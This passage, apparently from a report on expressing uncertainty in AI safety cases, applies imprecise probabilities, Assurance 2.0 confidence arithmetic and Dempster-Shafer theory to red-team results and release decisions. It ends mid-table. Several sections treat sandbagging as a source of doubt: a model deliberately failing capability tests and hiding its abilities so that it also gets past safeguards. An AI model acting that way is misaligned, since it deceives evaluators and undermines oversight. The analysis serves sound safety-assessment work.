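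The 0.66% is an upper limit on the probability that the next attempt succeeds, whereas the 1% in the rule of three is an upper limit on the true success rate. For the same set of starting assumptions with s = 2, the probability that the true rate is below 1% ranges from about 80% to 100%. Laplace's assumption alone supported calling a true rate below 1% "extremely likely" on the IPCC scale, but the whole set supports only "likely".

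### Allowing for tests that prove nothing

All this assumes that the tests represent real use. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 10% chance that they don't, and that in this case the results say nothing about whether a real attack would succeed. The probability of success could then be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds become

lower probability = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0

upper probability = 0.9 × 2/302 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 10.6%

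Each bound is a weighted average of two cases. In the case with 90% weight, the evaluators use the range from the imprecise beta model, and in the case with 10% weight, they use 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper.

The range is now 16 times as wide, and almost all of the width comes from doubt about the tests. The limited number of attempts contributes only about 0.6 percentage points. If the model failed 3,000 times instead of 300, the upper probability would drop from 10.6% to 10.1%, and no number of further failures could bring it below 10%. Halving the doubt to 5% would lower the upper probability to 5.6% with only the original 300 failures. An evaluation team with money left over should therefore spend it on making the tests more realistic, or checking how realistic they are, rather than running more of them.

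A single probability would hide this. To calculate one, the evaluators would have to choose a probability for the case in which the tests prove nothing. If they otherwise followed Laplace, choosing 50% would give an answer of 5.3%, while choosing 1% would give 0.4%. The test results don't support one choice over the other.

The 10% is also a point probability that someone has to defend. If the evaluators can only put the doubt between 5% and 20%, the upper probability rises to about 20.5%. A critic can then ask why the limit is exactly 20%, and whether that limit needs a range of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical answer to this regress is to go only as far as the problem requires. The exact limit matters for a release only if a different but equally defensible one would change the decision.

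### From a range to a decision

Suppose a developer expects deployment to be worth 3 units and a successful attack to cost 100. Holding the model back is worth 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the deployed model will face one serious attempt, which succeeds with probability p. The expected payoff of deployment is

3 − 100p

Deployment is worthwhile if p is below 3%. With the range of 0 to 0.66%, the payoff is between 2.3 and 3, so the developer can deploy without settling on a single probability. With the range of 0 to 10.6%, the payoff is between about −7.6 and 3, and the decision depends on the developer's rule for choosing under uncertainty.

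*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares most of the standard rules. The last rule in the table comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz.

| Rule | How it works | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (Γ-maximin) | Choose the option with the highest minimum expected payoff | Hold back, since 0 is better than −7.6 |
| Best case (Γ-maximax) | Choose the option with the highest maximum expected payoff | Deploy, since 3 is better than 0 |
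| Maximality | Reject an option only if one particular alternative is better under every probability in the set | Either is allowed |
| E-admissibility | Allow an option only if it is the best one under at least one probability in the set | Either is allowed |
| Hurwicz | Average the worst and best cases, with a chosen weight on the worst | Deploy only if the weight is below about 0.28 |

The Hurwicz figure comes from setting the weighted average to zero. If the weight on the worst case is w, the average is −7.6w + 3(1 − w), which is positive when w is less than 3/10.6. Someone who gives the two cases equal weight gets a negative average and so holds the model back.

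Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options but can differ when there are more. Suppose the developer could also release the model to a small group of customers, which would be worth 1 unit and would limit the loss from a successful attack to 40 units. Full deployment is better than this limited release if p is below 3.3%, and holding back is better if p is above 2.5%. At least one alternative therefore beats the limited release whatever p is, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality allows it because neither alternative beats it for every p. Compromises of this kind are common in release decisions, and a cautious board might well pick one that isn't the best option at any probability in its range.

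The rules that allow either option leave the board with a choice that the evidence does not settle. This could be an accurate account of the board's position, since no one has shown whether p is above or below 3%, though a board might see it as a failure of the method. If the evaluators gave a single figure of 0.4% or 5.3%, the decision would look settled, but they would have picked that number without enough evidence to support it.

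Worst-case choice does give an answer, and it is easiest to justify when an opponent is involved. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* describes it as the best available choice in a game against an opponent who picks the least favourable probability. Criminals who look for the weakest point in a system are a little like that opponent. But the most pessimistic member of the committee then decides everything. In the example, the developer would deploy only if doubt about the tests were below about 2.4%, and few evaluation teams could defend a figure that low. The rule also favours options with certain outcomes. Holding back looks safe here because its payoff is fixed at 0, but a fixed payoff would be wrong if a delay could also cause harm, for instance to hospitals that need the model to find flaws in their networks.

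### Elga's argument for sharp probabilities

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people should have single, or "sharp", probabilities. His argument uses two bets, offered one after the other, on something a person knows nothing about, such as a coin of unknown bias. In one version, bet A loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, while bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If a person's probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1, the expected payoff of each bet ranges from −10 to 15, so she may refuse A and then refuse B. But accepting both would earn her 5 however the coin lands, so refusing both seems irrational.

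The same thing could happen to a safety board considering two security measures, one profitable only if attackers use stolen passwords and the other only if they exploit software flaws. Each measure could lose money on its own, so a board that votes on them separately and uses the worst-case rule would reject both, even if the pair would be profitable against either kind of attacker.

Elga first claimed that no decision rule for ranges could forbid refusing both bets. Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, pointed out a kind of rule that does, and Elga accepted this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele replied that this kind of rule gives odd results in other problems, and that a rule can be legitimate even if it permits a person to refuse both bets. Others have said that Elga's argument concerns decisions and does not weaken the case for imprecise beliefs, since a person can be honestly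 unsure even if she has no perfect way to act on her uncertainty.

This last reply is correct but of little help to an organisation, which uses ranges to make decisions. A more practical answer is to judge plans as a whole. A board that considered the two measures together would see the guaranteed profit and accept both, even under the worst-case rule.

### Evidence that widens the range

New evidence sometimes widens a probability range instead of narrowing it, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model deliberately held back at exactly 10%. They then run a detection tool that gives a verdict of "held back" or "tried". They know only that the tool is right between 40% and 95% of the time, whichever verdict is correct. By Bayes' rule, either verdict turns the 10% into a range, about 7% to 68% after "held back" and about 0.6% to 14% after "tried".

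The philosopher Roger White published a more extreme example in 2010. You know nothing about a claim, so your probability range for it is 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether it is true takes a fair coin and writes whichever is true, the claim or its negation, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. She paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, which lands with the claim facing up. Before you looked, your probability for heads was 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your range for heads becomes 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had faced up. White objected that if you know your range will be 0 to 1 after you look, whichever side you see, you should already have that range before you look.

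Committee members who trust the detection tool and those who don't should react differently to its verdict, and neither group is making a mistake. They agreed on 10% beforehand only because their probabilities did not yet depend on the tool. The two possible verdicts also lead to different ranges, even when the endpoints are the same, as in White's example, because a member who trusts the tool raises her probability after one verdict and lowers it after the other. Eva and Stern add in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that something similar happens in a much wider class of theories of rational belief, so it would be unfair to count this against ranges alone.

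Using probability ranges still has a practical drawback. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone with a single probability, free evidence never lowers the expected value of her decisions. This guarantee partly fails for people who use ranges. A team that chooses by the worst case might therefore prefer not to run the detection tool, which is a bad incentive in safety work.

Dilation also shows why the width of a range should not be treated as a measure of how much evidence there is. The evaluators have more evidence with a range of 7% to 68% than they had when their figure was 10%. A wide range can mean that nobody has studied the question, or that several people have studied it and got different results.

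### Ignorance that never learns

The most serious objection for safety claims is that people who start with no opinion at all cannot narrow their range with any evidence short of proof, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose an evaluator's range for "this model is hiding its abilities" is 0 to 1, and the evaluator's set contains a probability function for every value in between. Whatever the evidence, some functions start close enough to 0 or 1 to stay near there after updating, and others still fill the space between them. The range is therefore still 0 to 1 after a thousand experiments.

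Walley accepted that someone who starts from total ignorance can't learn from data, and recommended starting close to ignorance instead. The imprecise beta model does this by starting with a range of 0 to 1 for the probability that the next attempt succeeds, but fixing s, the weight of each prior in the set, at two attempts. This limits how much the priors can outweigh the data, so failures lower the upper probability.

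This solution is fragile. Piatti and colleagues showed that if there is any chance, however small, that observers record a success as a failure, the upper probability of success stays at 1 no matter how many failures they record. This is because the set includes starting assumptions under which the model was almost certain to succeed, which makes every recorded failure look like a recording error. Only extreme assumptions have this effect. In one of their examples, with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, the probability of success is about 0.34 for nearly all starting assumptions and rises to 1 only when the expected success rate t is above 0.99999. Leaving out the extreme assumptions solves the problem, but the evaluator can then no longer claim to have started in ignorance.

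*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) extends the result to quantities that researchers can't observe directly, which it describes as by far the most common situation in practice. A model's ability in real use is one such quantity, because evaluators see only its test performance.

With sandbagging, the problem arises even without extreme members. Suppose an evaluator thinks before testing that there is a 10% chance that the model will deliberately fail every test, whatever its skill. If it does, 300 failures are certain. If it tries, and she otherwise agrees with Laplace, the chance of 300 failures is 1 in 301. After seeing 300 failures, she should therefore raise her probability of sandbagging from 10% to 97%. A second evaluator who also starts at 10%, but thinks an honest model has an even chance of being wholly incapable, should end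 up at about 18%.

The upper probability of 10.6% is therefore reliable only for some kinds of doubt. If the doubt is about whether the simulated network was realistic, and the model was equally likely to fail whether or not it was, the failures don't change the 10%. If the doubt is about sandbagging, the evaluators have to judge the 10% after seeing the results and support it with evidence other than the test scores.

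Opinion is divided on how much this counts against ranges in general. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is widespread for anyone who wants a credal set to include every probability function compatible with the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* raises the related difficulty that ways of escaping inertia seem to rely on something other than evidence. The philosopher Seamus Bradley defends ranges by comparing theories on whether they are coherent, allow learning, and are unaffected by irrelevant changes in how someone describes the problem. He argues that some imprecise models do better than ordinary probability on these three tests taken together.

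A safety team that wants to learn from tests has to exclude some possibilities at the start, and its safety case should state which ones and why. A single probability also excludes possibilities, usually many more, so inertia is a poor reason to go back to one.

### One range for each grade of confidence

Ranges also help interpret IPCC statements such as "very likely (low confidence)". Helgeson, Bradley and Hill attach the confidence level to the probability range itself, and allow several ranges for the same event. Each confidence level has its own credal set, and the sets for higher levels contain those for lower levels. Authors can therefore state a claim with more confidence, without new research, by making it wider and less informative. Instead of "very likely (low confidence)", they could write "very likely with low confidence, and more likely than not with high confidence".

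Nested sets of probabilities also resolve an apparent contradiction in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. The report assigned high confidence to the claim that climate sensitivity was "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, which leaves a probability of at most about a third for all values outside that range, including those above 6°C. It assigned only medium confidence to the claim that values above 6°C were "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most a tenth. The two claims would conflict if each event could have only one confidence level. They are consistent under nested sets, because the evidence strongly supports a limit of a third and moderately supports a limit of a tenth.

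The evaluator of the 300 failures could report her results in the same way. The grades in this table are invented, but the arithmetic is unchanged.

| Confidence in the range | Allowance for tests that prove nothing | Probability of success | Worst-case payoff of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 0–0.66% | 2.3 |
| Medium | Up to 10% | 0–10.6% | −7.6 |
| High | Up to 30% | 0–30.5% | −27.5 |

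According to the decision theorist Brian Hill, which row the board should use depends on the stakes. A minor decision needs only low confidence, so the narrow range will do. A decision that could cause great harm needs high confidence, and therefore a wide range. The board then applies a rule such as worst-case choice to that range.

This differs from ordinary expected-value reasoning. Suppose the developer wants to use the model only inside a sealed laboratory network, where both the benefit and the possible loss are a thousand times smaller. The break-even probability is still 3%, so anyone using a single probability would make the same choice in both settings. On Hill's approach, the developer could use the model in the laboratory based on the low-confidence range but not release it to the public.

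The approach gives confidence grades a definite role in the decision, which the IPCC's scales lack. Much of the argument then shifts to how much confidence a given decision requires, which is a value judgement. A developer that makes this judgement after seeing the test results can choose the row that permits a release. A regulator or board could prevent this by fixing the required level in advance.

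### Guaranteed safe AI

Two proposals from 2024 aimed to base AI safety claims on probability bounds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof could establish that harm is impossible or, more modestly, that its probability is below some limit.

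A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) addresses the case where nobody knows which world model is correct. Before an AI system acts, the proposed guardrail would search for a hypothesis that is plausible given the data and under which the action is likely to cause harm. It would block the action if the probability of harm under that hypothesis is too high. The method resembles an upper probability combined with worst-case choice, but it applies to each action rather than to the release of a whole model.

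The bound fails if every hypothesis considered is wrong in the same way. This is the main difficulty with deep uncertainty, where the danger may come from something nobody has thought to model. Adding hypotheses helps, but a large enough set will contain one under which almost any action looks dangerous, so the guardrail would block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues presented their results as theoretical and listed problems that researchers would have to solve before building a practical guardrail.

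Both proposals led to research programmes. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI in 2024, directed by Dalrymple. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI systems that could act as guardrails for other AI systems. As of 2026, no developer appears to have used a bound of either kind to justify releasing a frontier model.

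## Bounding the doubt in a whole safety argument

The top claim of a safety case rests on several smaller claims, and a reader can doubt any of them. Whoever approves the system needs to know how much doubt that leaves about the top claim. Modest doubts about the smaller claims quickly add up to serious doubt about the top one.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building a safety case and judging how much to trust it. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), explains that safety cases had worked well for traditional systems but were working poorly for new ones, such as autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

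Authors first build a positive argument in which the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are. They then search for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, they list the remaining doubts and decide whether the risk from these is acceptable. The goal is an "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Authors can also calculate a probability for the top claim, but only after the argument has passed these checks.

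To try the method on AI, Barrett and colleagues expanded one branch of the cyber inability argument, which claims that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support this:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The system goes offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

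The times add up to seven days only if there is no delay between the steps. Assurance 2.0 calls a condition like this a side-claim and requires authors to write it down. Each of the three claims also rests on one piece of evidence and one side-claim about it, for example that a successful shutdown drill represents a real emergency. The developer therefore has to be sure of seven things in total.

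### Why 95% overall needs 99.3% in each part

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, proposed two rules for combining confidence in the parts. The product rule assumes that the parts are independent and multiplies their probabilities. Barrett and colleagues made up a confidence for each of the seven parts, between 60% and 90%, and the product rule gives

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

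The other rule adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. Confidence in the whole argument is at least 1 minus this sum. Here the seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower bound is −0.5, which is uninformative because confidence can't be below zero.

How sure would the developer have to be of each part to be 95% sure of the whole? If every part has the same confidence p, the product rule requires

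p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27%

and the sum of doubts requires

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.29%

The two answers are close because parts that are each very likely to be true are rarely false together. With 70 parts instead of seven, each would need about 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues thought that even 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for claims about a technology this new, and that 95% overall might not be enough for a high-risk system. They also tried using language models as the experts who supply such figures.

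The sum of the doubts gives a lower bound on confidence in the top claim, however the parts depend on one another. The top claim can be false only if at least one part is false. The sum counts every such situation at least once, and more than once if several parts are false together, so it can overstate the doubt about the top claim but never understate it. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions behind this bound, but the bound doesn't need it. The sum is exact when no two parts can be false together, which is a different condition from independence.

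Under both rules, adding a premise always lowers the result unless the premise is certain, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby let safety case authors adjust the figure upwards to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce. The thorough case's lower score may be fair. If the seven-day claim depends on there being no delay between steps, a case that omits this premise is open to the same doubt but leaves it out of the calculation.

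### When each part has a range

Few developers could defend an exact confidence for each part. Suppose a developer can say only that its confidence in each of the seven parts lies between 0.90 and 0.99.

| Assumption about the parts | Lowest confidence in the whole | Highest confidence in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Independent | 0.90⁷ ≈ 0.48 | 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93 |

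If we don't assume the parts are independent, the lowest possible probability for the whole claim is one minus the sum of the doubts about its parts. The highest is 0.99, because a claim that needs all seven parts can't be more probable than the least probable part. It reaches 0.99 if the parts are all true or all false together.

Assuming independence rules out the best case as well as the worst, though it is often treated as the cautious choice. Independence also seems unlikely here. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, revision and shutdown may rely on the same budget, staff and research, so an underfunded team might fail at all three. Because such failures overlap, the whole is more reliable than the product rule suggests. A developer who wants 95% could not reach that with independent parts in this range, but might if the parts succeed or fail together.

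If all we know is that every part of the argument is "at least 90% certain", we can guarantee only that the top claim is at least 30% certain. Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges gives 67%, but that single figure doesn't show how uncertain the parts are or that the calculation assumes they are independent. A safety case that uses ranges should therefore give the range for the top claim as well as for the parts, and state what it assumes about dependence.

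If different people assessed the seven parts using different evidence, a developer can reasonably argue that the parts are unlikely to all be at the bottom of their ranges at once. But if one optimistic team assessed them all, the true figures could easily all be low.

Even when the overall figure is too uncertain to use, the calculation can show where more work would help. In the original example, one defeater was that attackers without AI had sometimes gone undetected for weeks, and another was that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues estimated that refuting the first would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are more useful for comparisons like this than for judging whether the system is safe.

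### Independent arguments for the same claim

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending their two rules for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that the results are always very low at the top of a large argument and hardly depend on its content. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a calculation according to how the parts support the claim. For three parts with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, this choice greatly affects the result.

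| How the parts support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| All are needed, and each is more probable if the earlier ones hold | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each deals with a separate, equally large share of the possible problems | Average | 85% |
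| Each supports the whole claim, but they all rule out the same problems | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The seven-day claim doesn't benefit from the new approach, because its three steps happen in sequence and the claims about revision and shutdown already assume that the earlier steps have worked. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplication is exactly right here. Multiplying gives 22% before allowing for delays between steps, and 17% after.

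Separate arguments for the same claim can greatly increase confidence in it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an automated analysis. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

Independence matters much more here than it did for the seven parts. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack and 90% sure that its safeguards would stop one. If the two arguments are independent, the remaining doubt is 1%. But a model that hides its abilities from testers might also get past the safeguards. If this possibility accounts for half of the doubt about each argument, the total doubt is about 5.3%, with 5% from the shared cause and 0.3% from both arguments failing separately.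 A third argument with the same weakness would lower the total only to 5.0%.

Bloomfield and Rushby handle such worries by multiplying the result by the confidence that the arguments really are independent. If engineers are 90% sure of this in the software example, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%. This seems too harsh, since testing alone gave 95% and would still support the claim if the two methods shared a flaw. Using 95% for that case, instead of zero, gives an overall confidence of at least 99%.

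More evidence of the same kind adds less confidence. Barrett and colleagues give a formula, taken from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which a second piece of evidence raises confidence most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. Someone who suspects sandbagging would expect another 300 failed attempts, so those attempts would add little to their confidence.

For more complicated dependence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which uncertain quantities influence which others, with probabilities attached. In one of their examples, software passes its tests 98.5% of the time if it is correct and 33% of the time if it is faulty. The assumptions already imply a 98.5% chance that the software is correct before anyone tests it, and passing the tests raises that chance by one percentage point, to 99.5%. A reader who sees only the final figure can't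 tell how much of it came from evidence.

### When a claim about risk might be wrong

If a safety claim contains a probability, doubt about the claim adds to the risk. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability.

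Suppose an evaluator claims that a system's failure rate is at most y, with a remaining doubt x about whether this is true. The chance that the next use ends in failure is at most y if the claim is true, and could be as high as 1 if it is false. Weighting the two cases gives

chance of failure ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

The earlier upper probability of 10.6% for a successful attack is an instance of this formula, with x = 10% and y = 0.66%.

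Now suppose a regulator wants the chance of failure to be at most 1%. If the developer claims a rate of at most 0.5%, the doubt can be no larger than

x = (0.01 − 0.005)/(1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.5%

so the developer needs to be about 99.5% confident in the claim. The requirement changes with the claim.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Confidence needed for a 1% target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% |
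| 0.9% | 99.9% |

A developer who is 95% confident in its safety argument can't meet the target, even if the argument concludes that there is no risk. To meet Buhl and colleagues' sample threshold of one in ten million per year, the developer's doubt about the argument would have to be below one in ten million. It is hard to see how a safety case for frontier AI could achieve this.

The same reasoning gives a worst-case value for the function f, which Barrett and colleagues left unspecified when they combined the probability in a claim (P_c) with confidence in the argument (P_conf). In the worst case, the system is certain to fail whenever the argument is wrong, so the chance that the system will be safe is at least P_c × P_conf.

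A developer needs less confidence in its safety argument if it can show that a wrong argument wouldn't be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation that replaces the worst case with an estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong. If that risk were 20% instead of 100%, the 0.5% claim would need only 97.4% confidence to meet the 1% target. The 20% estimate has to rest on a safeguard that still works if the argument is wrong, such as limiting access to a few trusted customers.

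Conservative Bayesian inference extends this approach to test results. Experts state only the beliefs they can defend, and analysts consider every prior that fits those beliefs. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, they then update each prior with the test data and report the worst result. In effect, the method combines a credal set with a worst-case rule.

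Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure, from work on similar models, that a model's success rate on an attack is at most 1%, and won't commit to anything more. Before any tests, the worst-case chance that the next attempt succeeds is 10.9%. After 300 failures it falls to about 1%, because a high success rate would make so many failures very unlikely. It is still about 1% after 3,000 failures, because her statement allows an assumption that puts nearly all the probability on a rate of exactly 1%, and no amount of testing can change that assumption.

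If she is also willing to say that there is at least a 50% chance that the model cannot carry out the attack at all, the worst case falls to just under 0.1% after 300 failures and just under 0.01% after 3,000. Reviewers should therefore ask what supports the 50%, because that one statement lowers the worst case more than 2,700 extra tests would without it. The calculation also assumes that the model was trying to succeed in the tests.

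### Belief and plausibility

Some researchers think that a single probability for a claim can't show whether there is evidence against it or just a lack of evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory separates the two by having an assessor divide a total weight of 1 among "true", "false" and "could be either".

Suppose a reviewer gives 0.7 to "the system is safe", 0.1 to "the system is unsafe" and 0.2 to "could be either". Her belief in safety is 0.7, the weight that definitely supports it. The plausibility of safety is 0.9, which is 1 minus her belief that the system is unsafe. With no evidence, belief would be 0 and plausibility would be 1. The range from belief to plausibility looks like a probability interval, but the theory has its own rules for combining evidence.

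Ayoub and colleagues applied this to safety arguments by asking assessors how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is, then combining the answers step by step up to the top claim. They hoped that asking both questions would stop assessors from looking only for support, according to Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Other methods use Audun Jøsang's "opinion triangle", which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

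Dempster's rule combines two independent opinions by multiplying their weights, discarding contradictory combinations and scaling up the rest. If a second reviewer independently gives the same weights as the first, belief in safety rises from 0.7 to about 0.90 and plausibility from 0.9 to about 0.94. But if both reviewers read the same test report, the rule counts it twice.

Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when sources strongly disagree. Suppose two reviewers explain the model's 300 failures. One gives 0.99 to a lack of skill and 0.01 to a broken scoring script. The other gives 0.99 to sandbagging and 0.01 to the broken script. The broken script is the only explanation both allow, so the rule makes it certain, even though each reviewer considered it very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many replacement rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details are not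 settled.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, five used Bayesian networks, and one used weighted averages. Where possible, they reproduced the inventors' examples and then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense.

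They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. The other three didn't pass the test, because two had no reproducible example and the third had an unsuitable one.

In one type of counterexample, a lot of good evidence masks a serious gap. If a developer has 95% confidence that it has dealt with each of 19 hazards but only 5% confidence for a twentieth, the average is 90.5%, though the system is probably unsafe. In another type, the average changes with how the claims are divided. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%.

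Another example is a safety argument that depends on a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% under one Bayesian network method.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the methods work, and found little. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed short pieces of argument on a five-point scale. The method's answers typically differed from the students' by about one point, roughly as much as the students' own answers changed when they repeated an assessment. Graydon and Holloway called this encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students to set the method's parameters. In a survey after a presentation on another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and none disagreed. Their opinion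 is weak evidence that the method gives correct answers.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids the counterexamples because assessors check the argument before they calculate anything. At that stage, assessors would reject a hazard claim with 5% confidence or a hazard list with 0.01%. The method also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so a drop in that confidence from 99.9% to 85% lowers the final figure from 89.9% to 76.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example with ten smaller claims contrived, since dividing the evidence should change the confidence in each piece. They again maintain that the counterexamples don't affect their method in a revised version of *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026).

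The reply deals well with extreme cases but less well with moderate ones. If assessors accept 19 claims at 99% and a twentieth at 70%, the average is 97.6%. But if the system is safe only when all 20 claims are true, the probability that it is safe can't be higher than 70%. The average is a useful measure of how much of the possible trouble the developer has dealt with, but it isn't the probability that nothing has been missed. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the calculation will draw attention to the weaker claim, and it will if people look at the individual figures and not just the overall one.

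Bloomfield and Rushby's reply also doesn't provide what Graydon and Holloway mainly asked for, which was controlled experiments or historical studies showing that a method's answers are trustworthy. They offer reasoning and worked examples, and admit that the numbers in their Bayesian network were "plucked from the air". They present the calculation as a supplement to the other checks, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

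### Doubts without a number

Some doubts in a safety case have no defensible probability. The developer in the seven-day example relies on monitoring because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from the remaining doubt about whether monitoring would catch such an attack, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the attack's novelty may make this impossible. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, by arguing in the safety case that society or the developer could withstand an unforeseen kind of attack.

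Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to sort leftover doubts into categories instead of giving them numbers. A doubt is significant if its risk is above an agreed threshold, and the developer then has to reduce it. A minor doubt's risk is below the threshold, but many minor doubts together might exceed it. An assessor might accept ten unresolved warnings from a code checker but not 100. This sorting works for familiar faults, but an assessor still needs some idea of how likely and how harmful a novel attack would be before calling it minor.

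Another approach is to count resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes this "Baconian probability", which Goodenough and colleagues proposed. If reviewers have raised eight defeaters and the case's authors have resolved six, the score is 6|8. The score is easy to check and requires no estimates, but it gives a spelling mistake in a test report the same weight as possible sandbagging, and a team that looks harder for problems may get a worse score. A board would learn more from a list of the two unresolved defeaters than from the score.

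### What to show executives

Numbers and words can both mislead decision-makers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously concerned about how seals would behave in the cold.

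Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a diagram with at least four separate ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the calculated confidence. They use "agreement" to mean that people with different incentives, including outside reviewers, have examined the case. A short text should explain the diagram and define terms such as "unacceptable risk", ideally with a probability and an amount of harm. An evaluator can add a signed judgement, stating why she accepts the case, which doubts she explored and what evidence would have changed her mind.

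In their example, the first three ratings are good but the calculated confidence is low, as they expect it would be for a real cyber safety case. They think an executive would be right to ask why. A low figure might reflect a weakness in the system, or simply the large number of claims in the argument. An executive who doesn't know this could reject a good safety case or learn to ignore the figure.

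Barrett and colleagues also advise stating the chance that harm will happen instead of the chance that it won't, since "90% safe" may encourage more risk-taking than "10% unsafe". This is sensible if the aim is caution, but it uses wording to influence the decision. Giving both figures would be more neutral. They also recommend drawing the full probability distribution as a curve when one is available, though they could not produce one in their own analysis of cyber misuse.

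They call for randomised trials with different groups of readers, along with focus groups and usability studies, and say that the people who designed a diagram shouldn't help evaluate it. They don't report testing their own diagram in any of these ways. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the arithmetic in December 2025 but did not study whether executives understand the results or make better decisions with them.

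## How international and national AI assessments state uncertainty

A safety case concerns one system and one decision, but governments also commission assessments of AI as a whole, which describe what the technology can do, what harm it may cause and how fast it is changing. Most of the ministers and officials who read these assessments can't check the research, so they depend on the wording of each finding. The two main international assessments mostly express uncertainty in ordinary words, while British cyber analysts, who write about some of the same risks, use the UK probability yardstick.

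### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second full edition of a series that governments launched after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, followed by shorter updates later that year. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

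Bengio and colleagues describe the state of the evidence without defining a scale of likelihood or confidence in either the introduction or the section on capabilities by 2030. Some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, have what they call "robust empirical evidence", while others rest on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They list evidence gaps in each section and warn that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. When experts disagree, they usually explain what "some" and "others" think without saying how many people hold each view.

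Three findings show how much a reader can learn about probability from this style.

| Finding | Probability a reader could infer |
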